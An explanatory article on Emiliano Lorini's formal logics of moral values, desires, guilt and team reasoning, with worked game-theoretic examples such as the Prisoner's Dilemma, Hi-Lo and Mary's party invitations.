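# Emiliano Lorini's logics of values, evaluation and other-regarding preferences

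## How Lorini separates values from desires

Emiliano Lorini is a logician and AI researcher at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and at CNRS, France's national research organisation. He builds formal models of agents that act on both moral values and desires. His main works on the subject are a 2011 paper on strategic games, papers from 2012 and 2016 on moral agents, a 2017 survey, a 2021 logic of evaluation that derives preferences from values, and joint papers from 2022 and 2023 on planning for robots.

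In Lorini's work, a value is a state of affairs that the agent considers morally good or ideal, whether or not the agent desires it. A desire is a motivation that comes from what the agent finds pleasant or physically needs. The two often agree, but they conflict when, for example, someone would like to keep their money and also thinks they ought to pay their taxes. Lorini asks how desires and values produce an agent's ranking of outcomes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually takes that ranking as given and works out what a rational agent would choose.

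### Worlds, preferences and utilities

Lorini describes agents using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. His survey *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, published in College Publications' *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017), gives the example of Mary, who wants to buy a Nikon reflex camera and to spend no more than 300 euros. She may or may not achieve each of these, so the example has four worlds. Mary most prefers the world where she gets the camera for 300 euros or less. Her second choice is to buy nothing and keep her money, her third is to get the camera but spend more than 300 euros, and her last is to spend more than 300 euros without getting the camera.

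This ranking of situations is Mary's preference. A utility is a number that represents how highly she ranks a situation. If only the order matters, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 will do. The size of the numbers matters once someone wants to weigh one motive against another.

All four worlds belong to Mary's information set, the worlds she cannot rule out given what she knows. In the shop she finds that every Nikon costs more than 300 euros, and she stops believing that her favourite world is possible. Logicians express knowledge and belief with modal operators, symbols placed before a sentence that change which worlds determine its truth. "Mary knows that p" is true if p holds at every world in her information set. "Mary believes that p" is true if p holds at every world she finds most plausible. Lorini (2021) defines both operators this way in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and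 their Change* and gives each agent a second ordering of the same worlds, by desirability.

People usually want something specific, such as a camera, rather than a complete world. "Mary has the camera" is true at several worlds, some good and some bad, so comparing it with another sentence requires deciding which worlds to compare. Lorini defines an optimistic comparison, which uses the best worlds for each sentence, and a pessimistic comparison, which uses the worst. The two give different answers in the shop example if Mary finds her three remaining worlds equally plausible. The best world without a camera, where she has saved her money, is better than the only world with one, so an optimistic Mary prefers to go without. The worst world without a camera, where her money is gone and she has bought nothing, is worse than the world with one, so a pessimistic Mary prefers to buy. The pessimistic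 comparison also fits the way Lorini measures the strength of a desire, discussed below.

### From needs and norms to action

In his survey, Lorini sets out a cognitive architecture, a diagram of the steps from an agent's motives to its actions. It begins with desires. Following Hume, Lorini treats a desire as the anticipation of a pleasant state of affairs, which moves the agent to bring that state about. Someone who desires sushi enjoys imagining the meal, and this moves them to go to a restaurant. Lorini also follows Locke in holding that people desire what they lack and feel uneasy without it.

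A desire often arises from a need. When a person's body runs short of water, the imbalance produces an unpleasant feeling. The person has learnt from experience that drinking removes the feeling, and so comes to desire a glass of water.

An agent with a value thinks that some state of affairs is good in itself and ought to come about. Acting on the value need not give any pleasure, and violating it need not hurt. Values also differ from desires in their origin. Lorini allows that evolution may have supplied some moral principles, such as fairness, while others start as group norms that the agent adopts as its own. In his example, a taxpayer believes that her country requires citizens to pay tax. Because she thinks of herself as one of those citizens, she imposes the obligation on herself. She then pays partly because she thinks she should, and would have some reason to pay even if nobody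 could punish her.

This explanation depends mostly on identification. On Lorini's account, a resident who knew the tax law equally well but felt no tie to the country would have only the fear of punishment as a motive to obey it. The survey presents this as a possible origin of values and links it to moral relativism, the doctrine that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some community's agreement. The formal models require only that the agent has values, whatever their origin.

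Desires and values together produce preferences. Preferences and beliefs then produce a decision through a rule of rational choice, such as maximising expected utility or avoiding the worst outcome. The decision creates an intention to act now or later, the agent acts, and what it senses afterwards changes its beliefs. The model also includes emotions such as guilt, which arises when an agent believes it is responsible for violating one of its own values.

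An agent who has both values and desires can face two kinds of moral dilemma. Lorini's soldier has two values that conflict. As a member of the army, he feels obliged to kill the enemy if that is the only way to defend his country, but as a Catholic he feels obliged not to kill. Adam and Eve face a conflict between a value and a desire, because they want the forbidden fruit but have a moral obligation to leave it alone. A theory with a single notion of "what the agent wants" would have trouble telling these cases apart. They do seem different, since Adam and Eve know what they ought to do and the soldier does not.

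### Harsanyi's view and Sen's

In the lecture slides *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, Lorini (2017) contrasts two economists' views of how values should enter into preference. On the view he takes from John Harsanyi, desires and moral values are separate inputs to one utility. On the view he takes from Amartya Sen, a moral value is a ranking of preference orderings. For example, an agent might have one ordering that puts its own comfort first and another that gives weight to strangers, and its morality would consist in ranking the second above the first.

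Lorini formalises Harsanyi's view. This is convenient because the agent ends up with a single utility, so the standard tools of decision theory and game theory apply directly, but it also has drawbacks.

Adding values and desires into a utility requires putting pleasure and moral goodness on a common scale, which means specifying how much pleasure offsets how much wrongdoing. Many people would say that no amount of pleasure can offset some wrongs.

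The other drawback concerns agents who disapprove of their own priorities, such as someone who gives in to temptation and wishes she were a person who did not. Sen can easily describe her as acting on one ordering while ranking another above it. On Harsanyi's view, her values have a low weight in her utility, and the model has no way to represent her opinion of that weight.

### What it means to desire "p or q"

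Weighing values against desires requires a strength for each. In *Nonmonotonic Desires* (2014), Didier Dubois, Lorini and Henri Prade, colleagues at IRIT, define the strength of a desire. They give every world a degree of desirability, where zero means indifference. The strength of a desire for p is the desirability of the least desirable world where p is true. An agent who desires p with strength 6 therefore finds every p-world desirable to at least degree 6.

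This has the odd-looking consequence that anyone who desires "coffee or tea" to some degree also desires coffee to at least that degree, and tea as well. Suppose an agent desires coffee with strength 6 and tea with strength 3. The worlds where it has coffee or tea are all the coffee worlds and all the tea worlds, and the worst of them has desirability 3. So the agent desires "coffee or tea" with strength 3, the lower of the two.

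Belief works the opposite way from desire. Someone who believes that it is raining also believes that it is raining or snowing, but someone who believes that it is raining or snowing need not believe either one in particular. In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade write that new beliefs shrink the set of worlds an agent considers possible, while new desires enlarge the set of worlds it would find satisfactory. An agent that kept adding desires could end up finding every world satisfactory. To prevent this, they require at least one world to have desirability zero, which implies that nobody can desire both p and not-p.

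The result is less strange if "desire" means something like having a taste for a thing. A guest who would enjoy coffee or tea need not plan to drink both. Plans belong with goals, which Dubois and colleagues keep separate from desires. Goals combine as beliefs do, so having the goal p and the goal q is the same as having the goal "p and q".

A less comfortable consequence is that whoever desires p also desires "p and q", whatever q may be, since all worlds where both hold are p-worlds. This is often harmless, as when Paul likes cheese and likes wine, and likes the two together at least as much as either. But if the wine is corked, it still follows that he desires cheese with corked wine at least as much as he desires cheese. To handle such exceptions, Dubois and colleagues look for a separate treatment in which an agent can desire something in general and desire the opposite in special circumstances.

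In the 2021 paper on cognitive attitudes, Lorini keeps a version of this notion, on which an agent desires p if none of its least desirable worlds is a p-world, and adds strong desire. An agent strongly desires p if every p-world is more desirable than every world without p. A strong desire for cheese does not imply a strong desire for cheese with corked wine, because cheese without the wine may be better still. But strong desire implies ordinary desire as long as the agent can envisage p being false, so Paul still has an ordinary desire for cheese, and therefore for cheese with corked wine. Strong desire is also very demanding, since the worst evening with cheese must be better than the best evening without it.

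### Moral sensitivity

Lorini uses a number m, the degree of moral sensitivity, to represent how much weight an agent's values carry against its desires. It ranges from 0 to a maximum, max. An agent with m = 0 is purely hedonistic and prefers whatever it finds more pleasant, while an agent with m = max is purely moral and prefers whatever its values rank higher. Lorini regards both as extreme cases, with ordinary agents somewhere in between.

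For agents in between, Lorini's slides state when a difference in desire is large enough to fix the preference by itself. Suppose the agent desires p with strength k and q with strength g. Then it prefers p to q, whatever its values, provided that

(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g

for every number h on the scale.

The slides give this result without defining utility, so any explanation of its form is a reconstruction. Three assumptions are enough to explain it. The first is that the utility of a world is (max − m) times its desirability plus m times its ideality, where ideality measures how well the world accords with the agent's values. The second is the rule from the work with Dubois and Prade that the strength of a desire is the desirability of the worst world where it comes true. The third is that the agent compares p with q pessimistically, by comparing the worst world where p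 is true with the worst world where q is true.

Any p-world has a desirability of at least k, so its utility is at least (max − m) × k, even if it is morally worthless and has ideality 0. The least desirable q-world has desirability g and some unknown ideality h, so its utility is m × h + (max − m) × g. The strengths of the two desires don't determine h, so the condition has to hold for every h, including the highest. If it does, every p-world has a higher utility than that q-world, and so the worst p-world has a higher utility than the worst q-world. The inequality therefore covers the case where the agent's values favour p the least and q the most.

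Let max be 10, k be 8 and g be 1. At m = 2, the left side is 8 × 8 = 64 and the right side is 2 × h + 8 × 1, which is at most 28. The condition holds, so the agent prefers p no matter how strongly its values favour q. At m = 5, the left side falls to 40 and the right side can reach 55, so the condition fails.

If this fails, the strengths of the desires alone no longer determine whether the agent prefers q, so one also has to look at the values. Adam and Eve's dilemma illustrates this, with invented numbers and the same assumed utility formula. Suppose eating the fruit has desirability 8 and ideality 0, and refraining has desirability 1 and ideality 10.

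| Moral sensitivity m | Utility of eating | Utility of refraining | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | Eat |
| 2 | 64 | 28 | Eat |
| 4 | 48 | 46 | Eat |
| 5 | 40 | 55 | Refrain |
| 8 | 16 | 82 | Refrain |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | Refrain |

Eve's preference changes between m = 4 and m = 5. But if refraining had an ideality of only 6, its utility at m = 5 would be 35, and Eve would still eat the fruit.

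The condition is equivalent to (max − m) × (k − g) > m × max. Even with the widest possible gap between two desires, 10 against 0, it can hold only if m is below 5. If m is 5 or more, no desire is strong enough to fix a preference alone. Lorini gives a mirror-image condition for values, with m and max − m exchanged, so a value can fix a preference alone only if m is above 5. The two conditions can therefore never hold together, so they cannot produce contradictory preferences.

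Exchanging desires with values and m with max − m turns each condition into the other, so apart from their weights, nothing in these formulas distinguishes a value from a desire. The difference lies in the informal account of needs and norms, and a modeller has to decide which motives count as values and which as desires. The choice is not always obvious. In the 2021 paper on cognitive attitudes, an agent at a crossroads learns that the other vehicle is an ambulance carrying a patient. The agent becomes altruistically motivated, and Lorini represents this as a change in its desires. A reader of the survey might well have classed concern for the patient as a value.

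Moral sensitivity, m, does not resolve the soldier's conflict either. Both of his motives are values, and m multiplies the ideality of every world by the same amount. If his values rank killing and refusing equally, the two remain tied at any m above zero. The weighting resolves conflicts between desires and values, like Adam and Eve's, but conflicts among values have to be settled when the ideality ranking is produced. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), a joint paper, handles both kinds of conflict with an order of priority, in which a "degree of morality" determines where the agent's desires rank.

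In a footnote to the survey, Lorini describes m as a personality trait that humans acquire from their culture or inherit genetically. In an artificial agent, the designer sets m and also decides when the agent's desires become active. Lorini imagines a robotic assistant whose desire to give an old person their medicine becomes active every day at four in the afternoon. The theory can be used to work out what follows from a given m, but it offers no guidance on which m to choose. With the numbers in the table, Eve eats the fruit if the designer sets m to 4 and leaves it on the tree if the designer sets m to 5.

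## From self-regarding to other-regarding agents in games

Eve can decide about the fruit by consulting her own desires and values. Many moral choices also depend on what someone else does, and Lorini uses game theory for these. A strategic game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing each other's choices.

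In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her more either way. The same is true for Bob, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. But real people often cooperate, and Lorini and Moisan (2013), in *When the Group Matters*, put the share who do at 30 to 40 percent.

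### Beliefs about the other player

Lorini's 2011 paper, *From self-regarding to other-regarding agents in strategic games*, presents a modal logic that combines joint action, belief, individual payoff and group payoff. A self-regarding agent performs an action only if it believes that the action maximises its own payoff. Because this depends on belief, two self-regarding agents with identical payoffs can act differently if they have different expectations about what their partners will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these expectations make no difference, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

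Other-regarding agents also consider how their choices affect the group. Lorini examines motivations such as fairness and reciprocity, and allows an agent's decision to depend on whether it believes others are willing to act for the group's well-being. Suppose Alice cooperates only with people she believes are public-spirited. If she stops believing this of Bob, she will defect, even though her payoffs and her concern for the group haven't changed. The paper also covers team-directed reasoning, in which people see themselves as part of a team and decide what to do from that standpoint.

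Economists more often represent concern for others by changing the payoffs. Lorini took this route too, in a model of guilt.

### Guilt as a deduction from payoff

Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) start from a fairness norm inspired by John Rawls, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. The ideality of an outcome is therefore the lowest payoff that anyone receives in it. As Lorini defines guilt in his 2017 slides, an agent compares the actual outcome with the best one it could have brought about, given what the others did:

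guilt = κ × (best ideality the agent could have reached − actual ideality)

The agent's utility is its payoff minus its guilt. The number κ (kappa) is the agent's sensitivity to the norm. It resembles the moral sensitivity m of the earlier models, but it has no upper limit and multiplies only the shortfall the agent could have avoided.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation has ideality 3, mutual defection has ideality 1, and the two mixed outcomes have ideality 0. Suppose Bob cooperates. The best ideality Alice can reach is 3, by cooperating too. If she defects, the ideality is 0, so her guilt is 3κ and her utility is 5 − 3κ. Now suppose Bob defects. The best Alice can reach is 1, by defecting. If she cooperates, the ideality is 0, so her guilt is κ and her utility is 0 − κ. When both players have the same κ, the game becomes:

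| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | −κ, 5 − 3κ |
| Alice defects | 5 − 3κ, −κ | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3 is at least 5 − 3κ, that is, if κ is at least 2/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every κ, because 1 is always more than −κ. Strong enough guilt therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one, and which of them the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

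Let p be the probability that Bob cooperates. Alice's expected utility is 3p − κ(1 − p) if she cooperates and (5 − 3κ)p + (1 − p) if she defects. For κ of 2/3 or more, cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 + κ)/(4κ − 1).

At κ = 2/3, Alice cooperates only if she is certain that Bob will cooperate. At κ = 1, she cooperates if she thinks the probability that he will is at least 2/3. Raising κ further lowers this threshold, but never below 1/4, so even an extremely guilt-prone Alice defects if she thinks Bob has only a one-in-five chance of cooperating.

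### Should the exploited player feel guilty?

In the top right cell, Alice has cooperated and Bob has defected and taken 5. Oddly, the formula assigns guilt to Alice as well as to Bob, although his is three times hers.

Alice counts as guilty because the norm covers everybody's payoff, including her own. She is the worst-off player, with 0, and she could have raised the lowest payoff to 1 by defecting. An impartial observer who cares only about the worst-off person would agree that defecting was better. But guilt usually involves having wronged someone, and Alice's cooperation harms only Alice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) model guilt as a failure to live up to other people's expectations. On that view Alice has nothing to feel guilty about, since Bob got the highest payoff in the game and she can hardly have let him down.

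The exploited player's guilt has a large effect on the model's predictions. Removing it while keeping everything else the same changes Alice's threshold to 1/(3κ − 1).

| κ | Threshold in the model | Threshold without the exploited player's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 43% | 20% |
| 10 | 28% | 3% |

So the disputed term makes sensitive agents much warier of being exploited, and it is the only reason the threshold never falls below 1/4. It would be more believable psychologically if it were called something else, such as resentment at unfair treatment. There is some evidence for such a motive. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested guilt aversion against inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, in a game where a trustor decides whether to rely on a trustee. Doubling the trustor's initial allocation roughly halved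 prosocial behaviour, as inequity aversion predicts, and Stringhi stresses the trustee's dislike of ending up with less than the trustor.

A modeller who wants a more ordinary notion of guilt might make Alice's ideality depend only on Bob's payoff. She would then no longer feel guilty at being exploited, but she would feel guilty for defecting against a defector, because Bob would have got 5 rather than 1 if she had cooperated. With κ above 2/3, she would cooperate whatever Bob did, and he could exploit her indefinitely.

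### Learning and evolution

If guilt leaves two equilibria, it matters which one the players find. In *Moral Guilt*, Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013) ran an early simulation of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. They created one agent for each level of guilt aversion from 0 to 10, in increments of 0.1, and paired the agents at random for 5,000 steps. Each agent kept a separate record of every partner and learned by fictitious play. That is, it took a partner's past rate of cooperation as the probability that the partner would cooperate next, and chose the strategy with the highest expected utility. Agents could not see each other's guilt aversion. Gaudou and colleagues scored the agents by payoff alone, without subtracting guilt.

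The simulation used two kinds of ideality. The first was the sum of the players' payoffs, in the spirit of Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Agents learned nothing useful under this rule. Those with guilt aversion below 1 always defected and those above 1 always cooperated, whatever their partners did. The more guilt-averse agents earned less on average because the others exploited them. The second kind was the lowest payoff any player received, after Rawls. Under this rule agents responded to their partners' behaviour, and the more guilt-averse agents earned more.

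Gaudou and colleagues repeated each simulation 20 times and saw no variation, even though the agents' first moves were random. This is surprising with Rawls's rule, because if two agents both defect at first, each will expect the other to defect again. Defecting is the best reply, so they should keep defecting however guilt-averse they are.

Lorini and Mühlenbernd extended the idea, also using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with fictitious play. They found that high sensitivity to the fairness norm benefits agents in the long run if they have time to settle into mutual cooperation.

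An invented example with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice opens by cooperating and Bob by defecting, and both have κ = 1. In round two Alice expects defection and defects, while Bob expects cooperation and cooperates. Each has now seen the other cooperate half the time, which is below their threshold of 67 percent, so both defect from round three onwards. If both have κ = 2, the first two rounds are the same, but the threshold is only 43 percent, so both cooperate from round three onwards. Over ten rounds each of them earns 29, compared with 13 for each of the less sensitive players.

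In the second part of their study, Lorini and Mühlenbernd treated the whole repeated game as a single encounter and let a population evolve, with more successful types becoming more common. Relatively high values of κ prevailed. Cooperativeness and sensitivity to the norm could also evolve together in a population that began with only defectors. The two traits plausibly depend on each other, since sensitive agents who all open with defection never find out that cooperation is possible.

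Fair-minded agents do well in at least one other game under a similar combination of learning and evolution. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, studied players who each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units of a 10-unit resource and get nothing if the demands total more than 10. Some cared only about their own share, and others also disliked inequality. Over 50 rounds against selfish partners, inequality-averse players earned about 236 units and selfish players about 228. Against inequality-averse partners, they earned about 234 and 223 respectively. Because the inequality-averse type did better against both kinds of partner, it took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sensitive agent has no such advantage over a determined defector and can prosper only by meeting other cooperators.

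These simulations help to explain fairness between partners who meet repeatedly and remember each other. They help less with fairness towards strangers in one-off encounters, which is part of what Gaudou and colleagues set out to explain.

### Why adding up payoffs is not enough

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma when players feel guilt, but not when each player cares about the total payoff. For Alice and Bob, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. However, adding up the payoffs fails in a simpler game.

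In Lorini and Moisan's version of the Hi-Lo game, Alice and Bob are painting a room, and each has to buy a tin of paint without consulting the other. If both buy blue they get 10 each, if both buy green they get 5 each, and if the colours differ they get nothing. Their interests coincide completely, and it seems obvious that they should buy blue. But both buying green is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Alice expects Bob to buy green, she gets 5 by buying green and 0 by buying blue.

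Concern for Bob does not help Alice choose. The total payoffs are 20 for blue, 10 for green and 0 for a mismatch, so green is still the best reply to green. Lorini and Moisan discuss a more elaborate utility, from the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, which mixes an agent's own payoff with the total and the lowest payoff. Since Alice and Bob always receive the same amount in this game, the mixture only multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. Guilt has no effect on the choice either. Under the formula above, whatever the value of κ, Alice should buy blue if she thinks the probability that Bob will do so is at least 1/3.

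Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". She finds the best combination of actions for the team and then does her part in it. The best combination is for both to buy blue, so Alice buys blue, and Bob reasons the same way. Alice never has to predict Bob's action as if it were a fixed part of her environment.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. In the version that Lorini and Moisan take from the economist Robert Sugden, the group's members must have common knowledge that they all identify with the group, that they all want its payoff to be as high as possible, and that exactly one solution is best. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

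### Volleyball players and social ties

Whether people identify with a group may depend on how close they are to its members. Lorini and Moisan tested this with two economists, Giuseppe Attanasi and Astrid Hopfensitz. They report the experiment in *Social connectedness improves co-ordination on individually costly, efficient outcomes* (2015), which the *European Economic Review* published in 2016. The participants were 70 members of a university volleyball club in Toulouse, 37 men and 33 women, from nine teams of seven to nine people. Each played with an anonymous partner, knowing only that the partner came from the same team, the same club or the same university.

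The players had to match choices, as in Hi-Lo, but their interests diverged. If both chose A, player 1 got 35 and player 2 got 5. If both chose B, player 1 got 15 and player 2 got 35. If their choices differed, both got nothing. B is better for the pair, judged by either the total or the lower payoff, but player 1 gets 20 less than with A.

In a second game, player 1 could refuse to play, which gave player 1 a payoff of 20 and player 2 a payoff of 10. A self-interested player 1 would give up the 20 only in the hope of 35, so a self-interested player 2 should take player 1's decision to play as a sign of A. Between team reasoners, the same decision is a sign of B, because its payoffs of 15 and 35 are the best result for the pair.

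Participants in closer groups made significantly more choices that benefited the pair, and so did those who reported stronger ties, for instance by saying how many teammates liked them a lot. Closer ties also made players more likely to believe that others would aim for the best outcome for the group, which fits the role that Lorini's 2011 logic gives to beliefs about others' willingness to serve the group.

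The reason closeness had this effect is less clear. Attanasi and colleagues point out that people with closer ties might care more about each other's payoffs, predict each other better, or reason differently. Teammates differ from fellow students in all these respects at once, and the participants all came from one club.

The same four researchers had already proposed a formula for social ties. Attanasi, Hopfensitz and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Social Ties on Coordination*, objected that team reasoning is all or nothing, since a person either identifies with a group or does not, whereas friendships come in degrees. They gave the tie between two people a strength k from 0 to 1 and defined an agent's utility as

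(1 − k) × own payoff + k × the best group payoff still possible given the agent's own choice.

An example from Lorini and Moisan illustrates the advantage. Bob chooses among the payoffs (8, 0), (5, 7) and (7, 4), where the first number is his and the second is Alice's. He picks (8, 0) if he is selfish and (5, 7) if he is a team reasoner, since (5, 7) has both the highest total and the highest minimum. In neither case does he pick the compromise (7, 4), which many people would surely find attractive. With the group payoff defined as the total, the formula selects the compromise whenever k is between 1/4 and 2/3.

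### Is team reasoning just a change of payoffs?

In 2021, the philosopher Hein Duijf showed that a credible change of payoffs can reproduce the behaviour that team reasoning recommends, which many theorists of team reasoning deny. He first showed that the usual changes fail, because the worse equilibrium of Hi-Lo survives even if agents dislike inequality, put some weight on the other player's payoff or return kindness for kindness. He then constructed a utility that works, which adds γ times the agent's own payoff to δ times the best team payoff still possible given the agent's action. If all the players belong to the team, exactly one combination of actions is best for the team, and the players care only about the second term, then that combination is the only Nash equilibrium.

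Duijf's utility has the same form as the 2014 formula for social ties, with γ = 1 − k and δ = k. If the group payoff in the painting example is the lower of the two payoffs, and Alice expects Bob to buy green, then buying green is worth 5 to her and buying blue is worth 10k, because the pair could have had 10 if Bob had bought blue too. She therefore buys blue if k > 1/2, which is Duijf's condition δ > γ. Seven years before Duijf's general proof, Lorini and his colleagues had a change of payoffs that leads to the same choice as team reasoning in Hi-Lo.

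This change is unusual, though, because it makes Alice's utility depend on how the outcome came about as well as on the outcome itself. If Alice buys blue and Bob buys green, they have mismatched tins and no payoff, just as they would if she bought green and he bought blue. But Alice's utility is 10k in one case and 5k in the other, because she did her part only when she bought blue.

For Lorini's 2011 treatment, this means that one may not be able to tell from choices alone whether an agent reasons as a team member or pursues its own utility, which includes a term for doing its part. A designer who cares only about what an artificial agent does could use either description. The case for treating team-directed reasoning separately must be based on what a logic can represent besides choices, such as the agent's beliefs and the reasons for its decision. Duijf also leaves open whether one can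 work out the team's payoffs without some collective reasoning.

His theorem does not cover games with several equally good solutions. If red paint were also worth 10 to each of them, the extra term would be the same for red and blue, and Alice would again have to guess which tin Bob would buy.

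## How the logic of evaluation derives preferences from values

*A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini 2021) starts from a list of values and uses no numbers, unlike the models of guilt and social ties, which start from numerical payoffs. It defines evaluation as computing a preference ordering from an agent's values and knowledge. The values can concern other people's welfare, or something as specific as lower greenhouse gas emissions. The logic leaves out desires, so it can represent the soldier, whose two values conflict, but not Adam and Eve, whose values conflict with what they want.

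### Knowledge, values and "at least as good"

In one of Lorini's examples, Mary is organising a party. Her close friends Ann and Bob have recently split up. Leaving either out would be unfair, but if both come, the other guests may feel the awkwardness. If whoever Mary invites will come, there are four possible worlds: neither comes, only Ann comes, only Bob comes, or both come.

Each value picks out a set of worlds in the agent's information set. "Ann comes" picks out the world with only Ann and the world with both. The language has three operators and one special sentence:

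- Kp means that the agent knows that p.
- Vp means that the agent has the value that p. It is true if the worlds in her information set where p holds are exactly the worlds that one of her values picks out.
- [⪯]p means that p holds at every world the agent ranks at least as high as the current one.
- The sentence id means that the current world is ideal for the agent.

For an agent, world v is at least as good as world w exactly when v satisfies every one of the agent's values that w satisfies. Two worlds are incomparable if each satisfies a value that the other violates. A world is ideal exactly when it satisfies all the agent's values. Agents rank only worlds they cannot rule out, and they always know their own values.

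The inclusion rule has a precedent in the logic of evidence. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) defines one world as at least as plausible as another if every piece of evidence that fits the second also fits the first. Philosophers have also built preferences out of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* entry describes a family of two-layer models in which a preference depends on a list of relevant properties. In many of these models the properties are ranked by importance, unlike Mary's values.

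### Which values follow from which

An agent can value p and value q without valuing "p and q", so values are not closed under conjunction. For example, Mary values Ann's coming and values Bob's coming, but she does not value having both of them come.

Values are not closed under "or" either. A doctor in intensive care values saving one patient's life, and when another critical patient arrives, she values saving that life too. She does not value saving one or the other, which she could satisfy even if she let one of them die. Lorini adds that this holds even if she knows she can't save both, for example because the unit has too few ventilators.

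An agent can also value "p and q" without valuing p, so weakening, the step from "p and q" to p, isn't valid for values. During the covid-19 pandemic, for example, someone might have thought that children should return to school with masks and social distancing, but not that they should return regardless of these precautions.

All this makes a value very different from a desire in Lorini's work with Dubois and Prade, where anyone who desires cheese also desires cheese with corked wine. The only remaining inference is that if an agent values p, and knows that p and q are true in exactly the same cases, she also values q. Lorini defends this as a norm for a rational agent with unlimited resources, but it is a strong assumption, because it erases the difference between what someone cares about and what merely comes with it. For example, if Mary values Ann's coming, and knows that Ann will come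 if and only if Ann's noisy dog comes, then Mary also values the dog's coming.

Different agents can have different values, but Lorini does not take this to imply moral relativism. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls may agree that unfair acts are deplorable but disagree about what fairness is.

### Ranking the four parties

If Mary's only values are "Ann comes" and "Bob comes", inviting both friends is her ideal world because it satisfies both values. She does not value having both, but that does not count against inviting both. Representing the awkwardness of having both requires giving Mary a further value, "not both".

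| Who comes | "Ann comes" | "Bob comes" | "Not both" | Values satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Ann only | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Bob only | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

No world satisfies all three values, so Mary has no ideal world. Inviting only Ann is better than inviting neither, because both satisfy "not both" but only the first also satisfies "Ann comes". The same goes for inviting only Bob. Inviting both is incomparable with each of the other worlds, even with inviting neither, which satisfies "not both" while inviting both violates it. The three best worlds, meaning worlds that have no better alternative, are therefore inviting only Ann, inviting only Bob and inviting both. The inclusion rule gives the soldier no way to decide either, since each of his options satisfies only one of his values.

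Lorini proposes a quantitative rule for future work, under which a world is better if it satisfies more values. This makes every pair of worlds comparable. If an agent has finitely many values, the rule agrees with inclusion wherever inclusion ranks one world above another, because a world that satisfies all the same values and at least one more has a higher count. The rule also compares worlds that inclusion leaves incomparable. Mary's three best worlds, for example, now tie with two values each.

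A tie may seem no more helpful than incomparability, but the two behave differently when the agent's values change.

### Adding a value

In the second part of the paper, Lorini adds an operator for value expansion, in which one or more agents publicly adopt a new value. Suppose Mary adopts the value "Bob stays away" without giving up "Bob comes". The world where she invites only Ann now satisfies three of her four values, and each of the other worlds satisfies two. Under the counting rule, the new value breaks the tie, and Mary should invite only Ann.

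Under the inclusion rule, the same three worlds are best. The only change is that Mary no longer ranks inviting Bob above inviting neither, because inviting neither satisfies a value that inviting Bob violates.

When worlds are compared by inclusion, a new value can turn a tie into a preference, or a preference into incomparability, but it cannot reverse a preference or make incomparable worlds comparable. An agent that keeps acquiring conflicting values will therefore rank fewer and fewer pairs of worlds. If Mary also adopted the value "neither comes", all four worlds would be best, and her values would give her no guidance.

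Lorini's text mistakenly describes the operation as removing preferences for worlds where the new value holds over worlds where it fails. The formula and the axioms correctly remove the opposite preferences. Defined this way, the operation matches one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to van Benthem and Liu, in which a public suggestion that p removes any preference for a world without p over a world with p.

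Mary's new value directly conflicts with an old one, which expansion cannot remove. Lorini plans to add two operations, value forgetting and value revision. Revision would add the new value and then restore consistency. If Mary gave up "Bob comes" when she adopted "Bob stays away", the world where she invites only Ann would satisfy her three remaining values and become her ideal world, even under the inclusion rule.

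### What counts as one value?

Counting settles more comparisons than inclusion, but its results depend on how someone divides up the agent's values. For example, "Ann comes without Bob" combines two things Mary already values, "Ann comes" and "not both". If it is added to her original three values, inviting only Ann satisfies three values, while the other candidates still satisfy two. Adding "Bob comes without Ann" instead would favour inviting only Bob.

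The inclusion ranking stays the same in both cases. Any world that satisfies two values also satisfies their conjunction, so listing the conjunction separately adds no information, and the same holds for "or". So the party and hospital examples, which show that values don't combine, don't affect an inclusion ranking as long as the agent holds the separate values. The school example does affect it. Someone who values only the return with precautions is indifferent between returning without them and staying at home. If "children return to school" is a value in its own right, returning without precautions is better than staying at home.

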